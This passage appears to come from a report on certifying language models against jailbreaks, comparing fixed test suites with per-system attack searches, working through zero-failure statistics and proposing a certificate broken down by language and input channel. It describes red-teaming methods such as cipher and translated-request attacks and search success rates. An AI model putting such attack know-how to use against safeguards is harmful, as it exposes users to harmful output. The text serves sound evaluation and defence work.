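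A fixed suite can also favour some systems over others. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack by trying different ones on three models and keeping those with the highest success rates. They also used one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, to help write the prompts for one attack, and then included it among the eight systems they tested. They found the overlap after running the tests and acknowledge that this model's gap may be too high. They estimate that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

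### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a system gives no harmful answers in 200 tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^200. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any p that would make the chance less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05,

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149.

The failure rate is thus at most about 1.5%. For larger numbers of tests, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same answer.

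| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small samples can't support detailed certificates. If a system responded safely to all 24 of MLCommons' plain requests about one hazard, its true rate of unsafe responses to such requests could still be 11%. Repeating those requests in eleven jailbreaks gives 264 responses, but they aren't independent tests. Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results by hazard for this release, partly because there are so few requests and partly because the judge makes too many errors for reliable margins of error. An "Excellent" grade, which claims fewer than 0.1% violations, would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure.

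Repeating requests causes the same problem. Suppose a tester makes 20 requests ten times each and sees no failures. If the model always treats a given request the same way, the 200 answers provide no more information about new requests than 20 answers would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%.

The limit also applies to the rate of answers the judge flags. If the judge catches only 75% of harmful answers, no flagged answers in 200 tests means the true rate of harmful answers is below about 2%, not 1.5%.

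Above all, the calculation covers only the kind of input the tester sampled. Olmo 3.1 had no failures on 200 English requests, which supports an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate for similar English requests. Thousands more tests in English would not have revealed its 13.7% failure rate on translated requests.

A certificate for ten languages and three input channels (typed text, images and speech) would cover 30 combinations, or 6,000 tests at 200 each. Each limit on the failure rate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so one or two of the 30 could easily be too low. To be 95% confident in all 30 limits while keeping each at 1.5%, the tester would need about 425 tests without a failure for each combination, or nearly 13,000 in total. Running that many automated tests is feasible, but having humans check the judge in every language would be much harder.

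### Should every system face the same tests?

The best reason to use a common suite is to make results comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena points out that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. That would help a regulator understand why two scores differ, but it wouldn't make the scores comparable.

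A common suite also makes it harder for developers to choose tests they expect to pass. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, and its developer can try ten independent tests and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Evaluators can also reuse the same prompts, translations and checks of the judge for many systems.

Developers can still train their models on a common suite if they can see it. Maple and colleagues therefore keep their jailbreaks secret and let approved auditors examine them. But secrecy makes closed models harder to test, since the tester has to send the prompts to servers that the developer may control. Maple and colleagues left closed models out partly to control who keeps the prompts and partly because the terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. Most of the strongest models are closed,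 so a certification scheme would need developers to allow adversarial testing and agree not to keep the prompts.

Attacks need to be adapted to each system because fixed ones understate its weaknesses. The Gemma results show this even within one model family. Some prompts, such as those using ciphers, are also harder for some systems than for others, so identical prompts don't always test systems equally.

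Searching for attacks on each system needn't take much computing time. Mitra's whole study took about 60 hours of GPU time on two machines. Unreliable results are a bigger problem. The three searches on Gemma 2 gave success rates ranging from 9.7% to 30.6%, so a certificate that relied on one search could depend heavily on luck. Giving each model the same computing time also doesn't ensure that the tests are equally hard, because a search method may suit one model better than another. And a developer that runs its own search has little incentive to find many successful attacks.

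Neither a fixed suite nor a search for attacks is enough alone to certify a system. A fixed suite can show that a system is unsafe and can often rank systems sensibly, as the plain requests did for Gemma. But passing it is weak evidence of how well a system will withstand an attacker who adapts. A search gives better evidence of this, but only for the methods and effort it used, and its results are less suited to fine comparisons.

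### A combined suite

A combined suite would use the same definition of harm and the same list of harmful goals for every system, but the wording of the attacks could vary. Testers would first send plain requests for these goals, then search for jailbreaks on each system with the same computing budget and several random seeds. The result of the search would be the share of goals that the attacks reached. A shared set of anchor items would help testers check whether the plain requests were equally difficult across languages and developers' models.

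MLCommons' current scoring standard would be a reasonable starting point for defining harm. Judges rate each response from 0 to 2 on two scales: whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and how much it helps someone carry out the act. For example, a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it would do well on the first scale and badly on the second. A separate set of rules turns the two ratings into a verdict for each hazard, so a regulator could change the threshold without re-rating every response. The standard also has judges decode replies in a cipher or foreign language and rate their meaning, which suits a test across many kinds of input. However, the automated judges still label too many safe responses as unsafe.

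The certificate would report results separately for each language and input channel, along with how often the system refuses harmless requests. It would also have to identify exactly what was tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues for a stable identifier for the model and configuration that a service actually runs. Without one, a developer could change a certified model without outsiders knowing. The same problem arises when another company hosts the model, as Microsoft's Azure does with OpenAI models. For a certificate that covers several kinds of input, the identifier should include the tokenizer, the image and audio encoders and any safety filters. A host that compressed images more heavily would change what the model receives without changing the model itself.

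A certificate should also list the changes that would invalidate it, such as further safety training, a new tokenizer or a new input channel. Similarly, the Code already requires developers to tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their safety case would no longer hold. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines that case, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

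Parts of this design have been tried separately.

| Part | Tested so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals and definitions of harm | Maple and colleagues applied one standard to eight open models | Judges accurate enough to certify each system on each hazard |
| Anchor items | Researchers have fitted them to existing test results | Using them to link certificates across languages and developers |
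| Search on each system | Mitra searched four open models three times each | Independent searches with equal effort on closed models |
| Separate results by channel | Research studies and MLCommons' pilots compare text and images | Official grades for images and speech in many languages |
| Stated scope | EU reports must include the conditions that would undermine them | A standard certificate with a system identifier, test budget and list of invalidating changes |

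No published study appears to have tested all five parts together, so it is unknown whether the combined results would predict harm in use better than a fixed suite. A trial could certify several systems with both methods, then give independent attackers equal time with each system and see which method's certificates better predicted the attackers' success.

When a new version came out, the tester could reuse the goals, scoring rules and translations. Replaying the old attacks would also be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and any success would reveal a weakness. The tester would still need to search for attacks on the new version, even if the two models' representations were very similar. Such similarity helps to predict whether jailbreaks transfer, but the tester could use it only to choose which old attacks to try first.

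The main part of such a certificate might look like this, with invented figures.

| Input | Plain requests answered harmfully | Goals reached by search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 0 of 425 | 9 of 100 | 4% |
| Typed Swahili | 6 of 425 | 15 of 100 | 11% |
| English text in images | 2 of 425 | 21 of 100 | 7% |
| Speech | not tested | not tested | not tested |

This is harder to use than a single grade, and a regulator would have to decide how many failures to allow in each row. But a single grade would hide the weakness to attacks through images, and a company that wanted to build a voice assistant on this system might not realize that nobody had tested it with speech.
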